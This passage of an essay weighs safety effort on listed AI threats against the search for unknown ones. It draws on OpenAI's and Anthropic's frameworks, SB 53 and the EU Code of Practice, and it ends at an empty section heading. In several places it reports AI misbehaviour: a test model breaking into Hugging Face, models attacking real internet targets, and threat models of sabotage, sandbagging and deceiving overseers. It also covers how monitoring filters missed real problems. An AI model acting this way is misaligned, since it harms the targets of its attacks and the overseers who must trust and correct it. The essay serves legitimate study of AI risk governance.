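# Dividing AI safety effort between known severe threats and the search for new ones

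## The choice, and what safety frameworks and laws now cover

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models test them for dangerous abilities before release. Some governments and independent evaluators also run tests. All of them have limited staff and time before a launch, and outsiders also have limited access to the model. They cannot investigate every way advanced AI might do harm, so they have to choose how to divide their effort.

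Most developers have chosen a short list of severe dangers, called *listed threats* here: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that act autonomously in ways their operators did not intend. A developer with one more team to assign can put it on *deep testing* or *exploration*. Deep testing is further work on a listed threat through better evaluations, trials with experts, and attacks on the model's safeguards. Exploration is an open-ended search for harms that are not on the list, or for unforeseen routes to harms that are. Explorers might let people from many professions use a model freely, or search records of real use for behaviour that nobody predicted.

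People who favour concentration argue that the listed threats account for most of the *expected harm*, which is the probability of each harmful event multiplied by its size, summed over all events. People who favour a broad search believe that the *severity distribution*, which describes how often harms of each size occur, has a *heavy tail*, meaning that a few extreme events account for much of the total harm. They expect many of those events to come from threats nobody was looking for. Even if the two sides agreed on where the harm lies, they could still disagree about how to divide the work, because effort should follow the *marginal return*, which is the harm averted by the next unit of work rather than the average over all the work so far. The first good test of whether an AI model can help with biological weapons may avert a great deal of harm, and the tenth very little.

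### How an if-then commitment works

A *frontier safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it will do if a model reaches a danger level. OpenAI calls its framework the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic calls its own the Responsible Scaling Policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counts twelve companies that promised at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit to publish a framework and did so, and six that promised but did not.

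The central promises in these documents are usually *if-then commitments*: if a model shows a named capability, then named safeguards will be in place. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a typical one for biology and chemistry. It applies if a model gives someone with only a basic technical background meaningful help towards making a known biological or chemical weapon, beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer. OpenAI must then have security controls in place, and it must add safeguards against misuse before it releases the model.

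The promise is based on a *threat model*, a step-by-step account of who or what causes a harm, by what route, and where AI makes the difference. Here the novice causes the harm. OpenAI divides the route into five stages (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release), and its evaluations cover all of them. AI makes the difference by supplying expertise that the novice lacks, for instance when laboratory work goes wrong.

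The commitment has no content unless it names a danger. Suppose a company promised to apply the right safeguard if its model proved dangerous in some way it had not thought of. No test would show when the condition was met, no engineer could build the safeguard in advance, and no outsider could tell afterwards whether the company had kept its promise. Stelling and colleagues describe the same structure using two measurements: when an indicator of risk reaches a set level, an indicator of protection must also reach a set level, and a model of the risk should justify the pairing. This structure therefore favours dangers that people have already described and learned to measure, and would do so even if every developer believed that undiscovered risks were the larger problem.

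The form can work for listed threats. By mid-August 2026 OpenAI had announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. On 1 September the company concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level, meaning that with suitable tools and access it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction. OpenAI's 2025 framework called for a halt to further development at that point until the company had specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI did pause work on Astra. The company had a rule to act on because it had written down a very similar threshold in 2023, when no model was near it.

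### Three things that people call a new risk

The two sides in this dispute both speak of "new" risks and often mean different things.

An *unlisted risk* is one that somebody has described but that a given framework or law does not cover. For example, when OpenAI invited the public to propose overlooked dangers, one winning entry was about using AI to set off a financial crisis in a strategically important country. The idea has been published, but none of the developers' frameworks described below has a threshold for it.

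A *new pathway* is an unforeseen route to harm within a category already on the list. Cyberattacks, for example, were a familiar worry long before 2022, when researchers noticed that text hidden in a web page or an email could take control of an AI system that read it. Security specialists had not foreseen this method, now called prompt injection.

An *unimagined risk* is a kind of harm that nobody has yet described, so any example must come from the past. Manufacturers adopted chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants around 1930 because the gases were neither flammable nor toxic. Chemists first proposed that these gases could destroy the ozone layer more than forty years later.

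Unlisted risks, new pathways to listed threats, and unimagined risks call for different work. An unlisted risk already has a description, and judging whether it belongs on the list takes reading and argument more than experiment. Experts often find new pathways when they test a listed threat in depth and are free to choose their methods, so a person can care a great deal about new pathways and still want all the staff on listed threats. Unimagined risks are the clearest case for searching without a list. An advocate of exploration who cites many new pathways has shown that developers get surprised, but not that they were working on the wrong categories.

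### What OpenAI has listed, and what happened to its search

In its first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI promised both to work on known severe threats and to search for new ones. The framework had four tracked categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, which included AI systems that replicate themselves or automate AI research. OpenAI planned to "go deep" in these categories, testing for worst cases, and to run a separate workstream for "unknown unknowns". Aleksander Madry, who led its Preparedness team, defined unknown unknowns for the US Senate as "risks that we might not yet realize we should be tracking".

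The workstream had a clear procedure on paper. The Preparedness team would follow outside research and monitor how people misused OpenAI's models. If it saw a candidate for a new category, it would make the case in its monthly report, the company's Safety Advisory Group would assess the evidence, and the leadership would decide. OpenAI conceded that its list of four was "almost certainly not exhaustive", and it included a row for unknown unknowns in a template scorecard, with a placeholder rating of "low" both before and after safeguards. But it had defined low, medium, high and critical only for the four listed categories, and it is hard to see how it could have defined them for unknown unknowns. Nothing in that row could trigger a halt, so the workstream could lead to one only by getting a risk added to the list.

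Its one well-documented product is a public competition, described in OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness*. OpenAI offered $25,000 in credits for each of the ten best submissions describing unusual but plausible ways to misuse frontier AI, and received hundreds of entries in half a dozen languages. Besides the financial crisis, the winners covered interfering with patients' medication doses, disrupting flights by radio, reconstructing classified information, and ransomware. Roughly 70% of entrants emphasised AI's power to make malicious people more persuasive, and persuasion was already a tracked category. OpenAI credited the contest with identifying new types of risk. The published winners include both unlisted risks and variations on cyberattack. Because the contest asked only about misuse, it could not have revealed much about what models might do unprompted.

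The workstream disappeared in April 2025. The revised framework tracks three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI now selected them by explicit criteria, one of which is that the danger be measurable. It removed persuasion, the subject most of the competition's entrants had raised, arguing that it did not fit the criteria and that many of the problems needed solutions at the level of society. OpenAI moved the subject to its usage rules and misuse investigations. Its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), described the revision as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most" and did not mention unknown unknowns. The blogger thezvi warned in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the framework's own change log is incomplete.

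OpenAI added a second tier of five "research categories": long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test), autonomous replication and adaptation, the undermining of safeguards, and nuclear and radiological threats. It promised to develop threat models and measurements for these, and to share summaries of its findings where feasible. The tier is a sensible way to handle dangers that people can describe but cannot yet measure well, and the 2023 version had nothing quite like it. But it is still a list, and for anything not on it, OpenAI kept a general "holistic risk assessment", drawing on internal research and outside experts, and a promise to review the tracked categories periodically or when it learned something significant. OpenAI had previously promised to seek out unknown categories, but now promised only to respond if it heard of one. Its staff may have gone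 on searching under another name, but the framework no longer commits them to do so.

The Preparedness team had been responsible for searching for new threats. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July 2026 and divided its work among senior staff by subject, but OpenAI denies disbanding it. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) prints a statement in which a spokesperson pointed to research leaders for "cybersecurity, biological and chemical, and AI self-improvement capabilities", all reporting to the head of safety. Those are the three tracked categories. The statement named no one responsible for other risks, but it was only a two-sentence reply to a journalist, so it is weak evidence of how responsibilities are divided.

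Since May 2026 OpenAI has had a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, with a different list of risks: cyber offence, CBRN threats, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and the newer document as an account of how its practices align with the law. Persuasion, which OpenAI had dropped from its list thirteen months earlier, is now covered again as harmful manipulation, though OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and prefers to address it by monitoring after release. The governance framework also sets a far lower bar for severity. It starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, while the Preparedness Framework is concerned with events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of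 dollars.

The Preparedness Framework will change again. OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the document. Most of the existing text dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Astra finding and an incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. "For AI, you should expect the unexpected," OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in Constantin's report. According to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company was still working in late September on a framework to codify safety practice during training.

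### What the other developers list

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has four thresholds:

- help for people with basic technical training in making chemical or biological weapons of a known kind;
- help for better-resourced groups in making novel ones, with potential for catastrophe far beyond COVID-19;
- "high-stakes sabotage opportunities", where an AI system has enough access and autonomy that it could covertly raise the odds of a later global catastrophe, for example by manipulating how a company trains its successors;
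- automated research in key domains, which Anthropic for now measures by whether AI could compress two years of past AI progress into one.

Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor, has no separate threshold for cyberattack in its main safety policy, although OpenAI treats the danger as one of three top priorities and paused a flagship model over it. Judging by the changes logged in Anthropic (2026), three later versions have not added one: version 3.1 clarified the definition for automated research, 3.2 strengthened outside review, and 3.3, of 26 May 2026, revised the threshold for novel weapons. The missing threshold does not mean that Anthropic ignores hacking, because the policy covers only the catastrophic risks that it prioritises most. Anthropic leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts, and handles legal definitions of catastrophe in separate compliance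 documents.

Google DeepMind's list is the broadest of the three. Stelling and colleagues found that, of the twelve developers, only Google DeepMind covered all four domains they had suggested: cyber offence, CBRN threats, harmful manipulation, and machine-learning research. The list also includes "instrumental reasoning", a model's ability to work out that deceiving or evading its overseers would serve its goals. Google DeepMind added manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own list.

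Nine of the twelve companies monitor two to four domains, and most do not explain why they left others out. Cohere, a Canadian developer, however, says it excludes nuclear and radiological threats and self-replicating AI because research on them lacks mature methods and clear threat models. Policies that rely on measurement tend to drop dangers that are hard to measure, which is also why OpenAI moved its nuclear category down a tier.

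### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, usually called SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Its definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. The harm must involve more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. It must also come about in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon; the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or the model evades the control of its developer or user. An AI-driven financial panic would fall outside the definition however much it cost, unless it came about in one of these ways. The wording would also exclude many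 cyberattacks in which a human hacker closely directs the model. Finally, the risk must be "foreseeable", which excludes risks nobody has imagined.

The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 gives them a way to show that they comply. Developers who sign the Code must always assess four risks: CBRN threats, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. They must also follow a structured process to identify other risks, considering possible harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code also provides for open-ended testing to reveal unexpected behaviour. Of the current texts compared here, it has the clearest duty to look for new risks.

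It is unclear whether that duty leads companies to identify new risks. In its governance framework, which also serves as its public summary for the Code, OpenAI reports "a variety of structured processes" for identifying systemic risks. Those processes produced only the four categories that the Code had already named. Readers cannot tell from the public text whether the search found no other risks that qualified or was itself minimal.

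| List | Chemical and biological weapons | Nuclear and radiological | Cyberattack | Automated AI research | Loss of control | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, under autonomy | Yes, under autonomy | Yes |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Yes | Research tier | Yes | Yes | Research tier | Removed |
| OpenAI, governance framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Under loss of control | Yes | Yes, exploratory |
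| Anthropic, version 3.0 | Yes, two thresholds | No | No | Yes | Yes, as sabotage | No |
| Google DeepMind, per Stelling and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as instrumental reasoning | Yes |
| California, SB 53 | Yes | Yes | Only without meaningful human oversight | No | Yes, as evading control | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Under loss of control | Yes | Yes |

Only chemical and biological weapons have a full entry on every list of severe threats. Nobody can yet follow the instruction to "concentrate on the known severe threats" without specifying which list to use, because EU rules can include a risk that California's omit.

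Governments also change their lists of AI risks for political reasons that have little to do with new evidence about AI. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute, the state body that tests frontier models, the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. They also gave it a new team for criminal misuse, including fraud and child sexual abuse.

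### Whether developers have promised to look for unknown risks

The most systematic comparison comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management. Stelling and colleagues there scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%.

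Those totals combine many subjects, such as security, auditing and the role of the board. The criteria most relevant to exploration concern identifying unknown risks, for instance through open-ended "red teaming", in which testers attack a model without a fixed target. Every developer scored between 0 and 10% on these criteria. On SaferAI's scale, 0 means that the framework does not mention the subject and 10% means that it barely acknowledges it. Amazon and the Emirati company G42 indicated that red teaming might reveal novel risks, and Nvidia indicated that it might test for "emerging risks", but none described an explicit intent to discover new categories. OpenAI had the best overall score for risk identification, 32%, largely because it carefully classified known risks. SaferAI scored the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, which did not include the workstream.

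Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) reviewed the literature in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* and reached a compatible view. They judge that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. The two studies are not fully independent, since Henry Papadatos of SaferAI is an author of both.

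The near-zero scores measure written commitments, which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge can differ from practice. They excluded research papers and the reports that developers publish with each model, and they note that Anthropic had described open-ended red teaming in 2022 but received no credit for it in this scoring. A company may explore a good deal without promising to do so. It may even have a reason not to promise, because California can now fine a developer for breaking its own framework, and it is hard to prove that a promise to search for unknown threats has been kept. The scoring also involves judgement, and SaferAI helped to write one of the twelve frameworks, G42's.

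Anthropic's scores are also out of date. They cover version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, and the 2026 rewrite has provisions that could detect unexpected threats. Under its threshold for automated research, Anthropic plans an "eyes on everything" state, in which it logs all critical activity in its AI development and uses AI to search the logs for security threats and concerning behaviour by staff or models. This would be a form of exploration, but only within the company.

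## The case for concentrating on known severe threats

Advocates of a short list of threats claim that the next team, or the next month of access to a model, will avert more harm if it is used to counter biological weapons, cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI than if it is used for a search with no fixed target. They accept that the list is incomplete. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published their rules for choosing priorities, which make the arguments for concentration easier to judge.

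### How OpenAI and Anthropic choose

OpenAI gives a capability its full attention, as a "Tracked Category", only if the risk meets five criteria:

- plausible: someone can identify a causal path by which frontier AI enables a severe harm;
- measurable: evaluators can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm;
- severe: a believable threat model ends in harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars;
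- net new: nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with those people using the tools of about 2021;
- instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

A risk must meet all five criteria, so even an extremely severe one does not qualify if nobody can measure it. OpenAI may still study such a risk in its research tier.

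The considerations in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, are closer to a ranking. An appendix gives them as follows:

- high potential damage, combined with a high likelihood of that damage;
- a clear role for AI in creating risk beyond what other technologies and background conditions create;
- scenarios that survive a sanity check against history, so that attacks which have been rare or less damaging rank lower unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change the pattern;
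- some additional factors, such as whether work on one threat prepares the company for others, and whether a threat would give so little warning that only prevention will do.

Anthropic selects what it calls "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks". It sometimes roughly estimates expected harm and otherwise reasons informally. Its criteria do not require a danger to be measurable or its harm to be sudden.

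An AI model that sabotages safety research kills nobody directly. Anthropic measures the harm by its effect on other catastrophes, and prioritises forms of sabotage that would raise the probability of a global catastrophe by half or more. If that probability were 2%, a rise of half would bring it to 3% and add half the expected harm of the original risk. That would put sabotage near the top of the list of priorities, if the estimate for the other catastrophes is sound.

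Anthropic's second report, in August, had three threat models. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a commentary on the forum LessWrong, lists them as misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. The subjects had barely changed, although the two weapons categories now shared a heading and "misalignment" had replaced "sabotage". The thresholds had become more specific. Under version 3.4 of its policy, in force since July, Anthropic considers the research threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly one of the reasons. For novel weapons, Anthropic asks whether a model could replace a specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit from a pool of perhaps a few hundred.

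Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has no chapter on cyberattacks. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds this odd but grants that there is an argument that hacking is not catastrophic enough on its own. Even so, a security blogger's analysis, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), identifies cyber as the biggest driver of change in the report. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" mainly because models had attacked real targets on the internet during a British government test. This gives some support to keeping a short list of threats, because broad categories can take in evidence about threats that are not on the list, but the attacks affected the rating only because they also looked like misalignment.

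### Three threats measured against OpenAI's criteria

OpenAI has not published a score for each threat. The table applies the wording of OpenAI's criteria to biological weapons, mass persuasion, and a slow loss of human influence, in which people and institutions hand decisions to AI systems until they can no longer take them back.

| Criterion | Biological weapons | Mass persuasion | Slow loss of human influence |
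|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes: a model coaches a novice through laboratory work | Yes: models run influence campaigns tailored to each person | Arguable: each step is believable, the end point less certain |
| Measurable | Yes, by proxy: tests cover each stage of making a weapon | Partly: experiments can detect changed opinions, but not the political result | No: the loss happens across a society, and no test of one model tracks it |
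| Severe | Yes: a novel agent could kill millions | No, on OpenAI's reading | Potentially extreme, but perhaps without deaths or economic damage |
| Net new | Yes, for novices | Partly: propaganda is old, but cheap personal persuasion is not | Yes |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes: nobody can recall a released pathogen | Usually not: opinions shift slowly and can shift back | Slow, but perhaps irremediable |

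Biological weapons meet every criterion. OpenAI did not say which criterion persuasion failed, but it referred to its definition of severe harm in its explanation, which suggests that severity was decisive. thezvi thinks OpenAI regards the dangers of persuasion as "mundane and reversible". If so, persuasion also fails the irremediability criterion. He does not expect the danger to stay mundane as models improve. He and OpenAI therefore disagree about how persuasive AI will become, and better evidence could settle the question.

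A slow loss of influence does not meet OpenAI's criteria because nobody can measure it. Its slowness would not exclude it, since a slow harm still qualifies if people cannot undo it. It also fits poorly with OpenAI's definition of severity, which counts deaths, grave injuries and financial losses, because a society could lose the power to direct its own future while growing richer. OpenAI excluded persuasion because it judged the danger too small, but it did not exclude a slow loss of influence for that reason.

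### A few threats may hold most of the expected harm

One argument for concentrating on severe threats is that slightly reducing a large threat can save more lives than eliminating a smaller one. Suppose that each year engineered pandemics have a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing ten million people, and bad medical advice from chatbots is certain to kill 500. The pandemics account for 10,000 expected deaths a year. A team that cuts their probability by a tenth saves 1,000 expected lives a year, twice as many as a team that eliminates the bad advice.

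The argument is stronger for harms that cannot be reversed. When a chatbot gives bad advice, the developer can retrain it, courts can award damages and regulators can write a rule. Trial and error works fairly well for harms that people survive and notice, but not for a contagious pathogen after release, and perhaps not for an AI system that has escaped its operators' control. Defenders of concentration would therefore focus scarce preventive work on dangers that allow no second attempt and leave the others to institutions that learn from mistakes. Anthropic makes a similar division. Its safeguards staff work on self-harm, child safety and users' delusions, and its economists track AI's effects on jobs, but none of these subjects has a chapter in the risk reports.

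Advocates of a short list do not all agree on which known threats are most severe. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies closely, considered biological and cyber misuse relatively low-stakes in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 LessWrong post. He reasoned that if a model runs only on the developer's servers, the company will probably notice small-scale misuse before large-scale misuse occurs and can then withdraw the model. He worried more about OpenAI's weak safeguards against models that scheme against their overseers. His reasoning does not apply to models whose weights anyone can download, and it holds for other models only if the early misuse is small enough to survive.

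A larger gap in the argument is that the calculation compares listed threats only with smaller known ones, such as bad medical advice. It cannot establish that listed threats outweigh dangers nobody has described, because nobody has a probability estimate for those. To show that, the argument's advocates need evidence about the distribution of past severe harms and whether people saw them coming.

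### A shallow test settles nothing

The second argument is that an evaluation has to reach a certain depth before it is useful. This holds even if nobody can say which threat is largest.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model could guide a novice to a biological weapon, and would add costly safeguards at any probability above 10%. It runs a quick multiple-choice test, which flags 70% of dangerous models but also 40% of harmless ones, since many harmless models can answer textbook biology questions. If the test flags the model, the probability of danger rises to about 30%. If not, it falls to about 11%. The developer adds the safeguards either way, so the test doesn't affect its decision. Now suppose it runs a thorough evaluation instead, which flags 95% of dangerous models and only 10% of harmless ones. A flag raises the probability to about 70%, and a clean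 result lowers it to about 1%, which is low enough for the developer to skip the safeguards. If the developer had spread the same effort over four threats, it might have had only a quick test for each, and none might have improved its decisions.

Thorough evaluations take a lot of work. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic combined attacks by experts with automated tests and two uplift trials, which measure how much better people do a task with the model's help. One trial covered virology protocols and the other a catastrophic biological scenario. OpenAI runs automated evaluations on every model its framework covers and adds "deep dives", which can include laboratory studies, when its Safety Advisory Group needs more evidence. OpenAI regards any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what users may later achieve. Stein-Perlman objected that a safety evaluation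 is meant to find an upper bound, and that OpenAI should add a margin for the better techniques still to come. If he is right, even the deep dives need to be more thorough.

Even after all this work, the results can be unclear. Anthropic decided that the later Claude Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought the model could significantly help well-resourced groups if it had no safeguards. People who favour concentration see such doubts as a reason to assign more staff to biology.

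Safeguards need to be just as specific. OpenAI first lists the plausible ways a planned release could lead to severe harm. It then chooses safeguards for each one and decides how to measure each safeguard and how effective it must be. A filter that blocks help with pathogens, for example, requires a policy on which biology content to allow, a supply of realistic dangerous requests, and testers who know what a capable attacker would ask next.

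Even the most mature safeguards can have large gaps. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the contractors who rate Claude's answers used it from May 2025 to April 2026 without the filters that block dangerous biology. About 50,000 people, vetted only by the contracting firms, had roughly 133 million exchanges with it. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse. Still, the gap lasted eleven months in a threat category that every safety framework lists and that Anthropic had made a top priority. This is strong evidence that work on known threats is far from finished.

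Anthropic adds that deep work on one threat also helps with others. It expects concentration to produce "robust (and often partially generalizable) safeguards", and fears "spreading ourselves thin" over a longer list. Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 for general release, offers some support for this. When its filters detect a hacking request, they send it to a weaker model. Anthropic's main policy has no cyber threshold, but the company was able to use the same kind of tool against hacking that it had developed for biology.

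The threshold argument is a good reason to finish an evaluation, but not to repeat one that has already answered its question. Anthropic already treats its strongest models as able to help novices with known weapons and protects them accordingly, so another study confirming this would change little. The search for new threats may also have a minimum useful size, in which case a token effort would be as wasteful as a shallow weapons test. And success against threats that a developer has prepared for may be weak evidence of safety against others. Anthropic analyses eight pathways by which a misaligned model could cause catastrophe, and thezvi replies that handling those eight would be good evidence of general safety only if Anthropic had not planned for them specifically. He compares this to a held-out test set, the questions that researchers keep out of a model's training so that its score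 is meaningful.

### Outsiders can check only a measurable promise

Holden Karnofsky made the best-known case for building safety policy around a few clear triggers. He co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, whose president is his wife. The main example in his *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is close to OpenAI's promise on biology. If a model could walk a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must delay it unless the safeguards are ready.

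People who disagree about AI can accept the same conditional commitment. Someone who expects models to remain useless to terrorists expects to give up nothing by agreeing to safeguards in case they do not, while someone who expects the danger next year gets a binding plan. Karnofsky argued in 2023 that conditional pauses could therefore win much broader support than an immediate one. The condition has to be clear, because a sceptic who agrees to "act if something alarming happens" has no idea what the commitment will require.

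His follow-up, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), explains which capabilities deserve this treatment. A good tripwire capability should be connected to a credible threat model with very high potential damage, be described clearly enough to guide the design of tests, and be one that might arrive fairly soon. Karnofsky also wanted the necessary safeguards to be difficult because, he argued, a company needs no advance commitment to do something easy. These conditions keep the list short. Many real harms don't meet them because the remedy is simple, the damage is modest, or nobody can say what to test for.

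Specific claims help outsiders hold a company to account. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, examined Anthropic's argument with access to unpublished material and found that it did not adequately support the conclusion. METR could judge the argument because Anthropic had named a danger, rated the risk and given reasons. A general assurance that the company was watching for unexpected threats would have given reviewers much less to examine.

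Recent experience suggests that triggers may not stay clear. Anthropic now concedes that it cannot specify in much detail, in advance, which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes its admission that its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". In a newer Anthropic test, models diagnose past problems from the company's own research. Its best internal model scores 62.8%, and Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score about 85%. This test may well be useful until models become too capable for it as well.

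Companies can also change their commitments. Karnofsky allowed for this with "escape clauses", which would release a developer from its commitment if a rival without one came close to building more capable models. Anthropic went further in February 2026 by separating the measures it will take on its own from stricter ones that it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to follow alone. thezvi expects any leading developer to rewrite a threshold if a model crosses it but seems harmless. Measurable triggers are valuable because they let outsiders see such changes, but they do not prevent them.

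### Open search has no natural end

When OpenAI tests a model for a tracked danger, its Safety Advisory Group can end the inquiry by finding that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or it can order a deeper investigation. A search for unnamed harms has no comparable end point. If people find nothing, there may be nothing to find, or they may have looked in the wrong places, and there are always more places to look. A manager therefore cannot tell from the results whether to assign more people to the search.

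Stein-Perlman welcomed the removal of OpenAI's search for "unknown unknowns" from its 2025 framework, writing, "good, that never made sense and OpenAI ignored it." He did not elaborate, but both complaints fit the history of the undefined scorecard row and the single public competition. He also considered the company's promises too vague to constrain it, so he was not making excuses for it.

A broad search can also produce more leads than anyone can follow. In February 2026 an AI monitor was checking a sample of what Claude did inside Anthropic and flagging about 10,000 suspicious actions a week. Other models filtered and summarised these, and a human researcher read around 20 transcripts, a number that rose to about 50 by August. According to thezvi, the filtering reduced false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the real problems. This monitor has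 a list of behaviours to look for, and a search without one would presumably flag more. Anthropic copes by favouring major problems that it has already observed. It is less likely to investigate failures that are rare and have "no clear path to catastrophe", so in effect it uses known threats to decide which oddities deserve attention.

This is the weakest of the four arguments. If OpenAI ignored its workstream, the workstream's failure is evidence about OpenAI's priorities and only weak evidence about what a serious search would find. The missing stopping rule is also a smaller problem than it looks. Companies fund basic research without knowing when it will be finished, by setting a budget and reviewing the results. A well-funded search that changed no decisions would count against exploration, but OpenAI's workstream was not such a search.

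### Whether "measurable" selects what is easy to test

Critics can object that a rule favouring measurable dangers will steer effort towards whatever is convenient to test. For example, OpenAI moved nuclear weapons from its main list to its research tier partly because nobody can study them fully outside classified settings, which has no bearing on how many people a nuclear weapon would kill. OpenAI also had other reasons, including the difficulty of obtaining fissile material.

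Anthropic has no measurability criterion, but ease of measurement still affects its work. Its threshold for automated research covers energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI, but for now it formally evaluates only AI research, partly because that field is "more tractable to assess". For robotics, the August report relied on one interviewee, who estimated that AI had sped up the work by about 10%.

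Defenders reply that whether a danger can be measured determines which tool to use, and that a danger without a test can still get attention in OpenAI's research tier and move to a higher tier later. They can add that any sensible allocation of effort considers tractability, because the next team should not be assigned to a danger, however large, if another year of work on it would achieve nothing.

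The reply succeeds for commitments, because a company should not promise to halt at a threshold it cannot detect. It is a much weaker guide to staffing, since a test may be missing only because few people have tried to build one. If staff are assigned to dangers that already have tests, and those staff build most of the new tests, neglected dangers will stay neglected. OpenAI's research tier could prevent this, but only for the dangers it includes, and OpenAI included neither persuasion nor a slow loss of human influence.

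### The military uses that the lists leave out

Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker object to the contents of the list. Khlaaf and West are at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, and Whittaker is president of the messaging service Signal. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), they argue that the preoccupation with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is narrow and hypothetical, and that it has crowded out discussion of how armed forces already use AI for intelligence, surveillance, target selection and reconnaissance. One of their examples is Israel's use of AI systems to choose targets in Gaza. They argue that errors in such uses already put civilians' lives at risk.

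They also make a technical argument. Developers train commercial models on huge amounts of personal data, and nobody has a reliable way to stop that data from contributing to surveillance and targeting, including by hostile states. Armed forces that build on commercial models also give their enemies new ways to attack them, such as planting corrupted material in the training data. Policies designed around weapons of mass destruction, such as rules that apply only to models trained with very large amounts of computing power, do little to address these risks. The three authors suggest it may be necessary to keep military systems and personal data entirely separate from commercial models.

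OpenAI's framework has a gap that fits their complaint. It covers two main sources of severe harm, malicious users and misaligned models, but an army using a model under contract for the purpose it paid for is neither.

One reply is that other institutions are responsible for how states use surveillance and force. Laws of war, procurement rules and data protection govern that use, and no test before release could settle whether a government will choose its targets lawfully. This reply has some merit, but developers choose their customers and write the terms of use, so they keep some of the responsibility. Defenders of the current lists can also reply that a pandemic could kill far more people than faulty targeting. That may be true, but it compares an estimate of something that has not happened with deaths that are happening now. Anthropic's own criteria complicate the comparison, because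 they give lower priority to kinds of attack that have been rare or less damaging, and biological terrorism has been very rare while war has not. To rank biology higher, Anthropic has to rely on its exception for cases where AI is likely to change the historical pattern. Its evaluations give it some grounds to do that, but a critic could claim the same exception for AI in warfare.

Military surveillance and targeting, the risks Khlaaf, West and Whittaker raise, are already known but unlisted. A company that accepted the critique could add them to its list and concentrate on that list as much as before, so the critique does not make Khlaaf, West and Whittaker advocates of open search.

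## The case for a broad search for new threats

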